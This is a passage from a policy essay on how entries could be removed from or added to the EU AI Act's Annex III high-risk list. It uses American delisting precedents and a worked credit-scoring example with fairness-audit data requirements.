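The American record suggests that a demanding procedure can still release firms and wastes from their duties. The EPA granted just over half of the 223 waste petitions it decided. All four financial firms left within about five years of being designated, although the council could release a firm only by a two-thirds vote. Compton and Patterson blamed the early waste backlog partly on too few staff and on fear that the public would see any delisting as a "sell-out". A better procedure would not fix either problem. The four financial firms were also large and could afford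 to argue their cases for years, whereas an entry on an AI list does not belong to any single company.

The published assessments would show whether the procedure was working. If independent assessors recommended ten removals in a decade and the Commission made none, it would be acting like the American legislatures that kept licensing laws against their own reviewers' advice.

### Lobbying and planning

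Another objection is that allowing removals invites lobbying. Prudential's release partly supports this, because the council's approach changed with the administration. The same could happen in Brussels if a new Commission wanted to show it was cutting red tape.

But firms already lobby legislators, who can shorten the list without any evidence that a use has become safer, as the machinery transfer showed. A formal procedure would at least require petitioners to put their claims in writing, where critics could test them. A company that lost its petition could still ask Parliament for an amendment, but the published assessment would make that request harder to justify. To prevent repeated attempts, the regulator could refuse a new petition on the same entry for three years unless it contained substantial new evidence.

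Firms also need enough certainty to plan. A provider might delay spending on documentation if it thought the entry covering its system could soon be removed. Three rules would reduce this problem. A pending petition should not suspend any duties, a new entry should stay for a minimum period unless it was plainly a mistake, and firms should get a year's notice before an entry is relisted, unless the relisting is urgent. Some uncertainty would remain, and firms that had already paid to comply would resent a removal that spared slower competitors the expense.

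A permanent list doesn't guarantee certainty either. On 8 July 2026, the European Union adopted a regulation postponing the Annex III duties, less than four weeks before they were due to begin. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, noted that GE Capital's release proved that exit was possible but didn't show what a different kind of firm would have to do. Publishing clear exit conditions could make planning easier, because firms would know what was required before they invested.

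### Credit scoring as an example

Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except AI used to detect fraud. Nobody yet has the data to decide whether this entry should be removed, but it illustrates how each step would work.

Legislators listed credit scoring because a score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and because scoring can discriminate. They set no condition for taking it off the list, so the Commission would have to publish one. The condition might be that men and women who score just below a lender's cut-off would repay at rates within one percentage point of each other, with similar limits for other groups. It might also require that applicants can correct wrong data and have a person review a refusal.

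At a scheduled review, reviewers would hear arguments for all four outcomes. The European Commission has received requests to widen the credit scoring entry to cover tenant screening and phone contracts. Lenders might ask the Commission to exclude simple formulas with a few published inputs. They can't use the exemption for individual systems, because credit scoring involves profiling people.

An association of lenders could petition to remove an entry and disclose which of its members sell scoring software, how much those members would save, and who paid for the association's studies. A consumer group could petition to widen the entry, and the same assessor could examine both petitions.

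**Independent assessment.** The assessor would need the following data:

| Question | Data needed | Where the case might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score treat groups equally? | Repayment by applicants from each group near the cut-off | Lenders rarely record ethnicity or disability |
| How often is it wrong because of bad data? | Audits of randomly chosen scores | Many people never learn that their file contains an error |
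| Does the technique stay the same? | Records of model changes at each lender | Lenders may move from fixed formulas to general-purpose models |
| Does other law give enough protection? | Results of complaints and enforcement | A right that few people use protects few people |

The first question is the hardest, because a lender sees whether the people it accepts repay but not whether the people it refuses would have. Lenders could find out by approving a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. If the women in that sample repaid more often than the men, the score would be setting a higher bar for women. If about 90% of the sample repaid, estimating the difference between the two repayment rates to within one percentage point would take about 6,900 loans to each sex. With loans of €2,000, lenders would lose about €2.8 million if every defaulter repaid nothing. Some borrowers would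 also take on debts they couldn't afford, so the trial would need a cap on loan size and some protection for people who defaulted.

The assessor would then apply the criteria in Article 7. Credit scoring can bring benefits, for instance by letting people with little borrowing history show that they are reliable. Other laws also offer some protection. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and consumer credit rules that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 let applicants ask for an explanation and a human review. Some criteria weigh against removal, because people who need a loan often can't avoid being scored and lenders have far more power than applicants. Neither the data protection law nor the consumer credit rules require developers to check a scoring system's training data for bias before selling the system. The petition could therefore fail the rule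 that protection must not fall, even if the audits found little discrimination.

If the evidence was good for simple formulas but poor for newer models, the Commission could narrow the entry instead of removing it. It would have to define "simple formula" carefully, or providers would describe complex products as simple ones. It would then publish its reasons and wait for the objection period to end.

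**Monitoring and relisting.** Borrowers can take years to default, and a score that works in good times may fail in a recession. Monitoring would therefore have to last longer than for exam software, perhaps long enough to include a recession. The Commission could restore the duties if two independent audits found a gap of more than one percentage point, or if more than a quarter of the exempt lenders switched techniques.

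A removal that relied on data collected under the duties could hardly take effect before the middle of 2032. The duties begin in December 2027, and lenders would need about two years to see how loans made in 2028 turned out. Assessment, decision and objections would take another 18 months.
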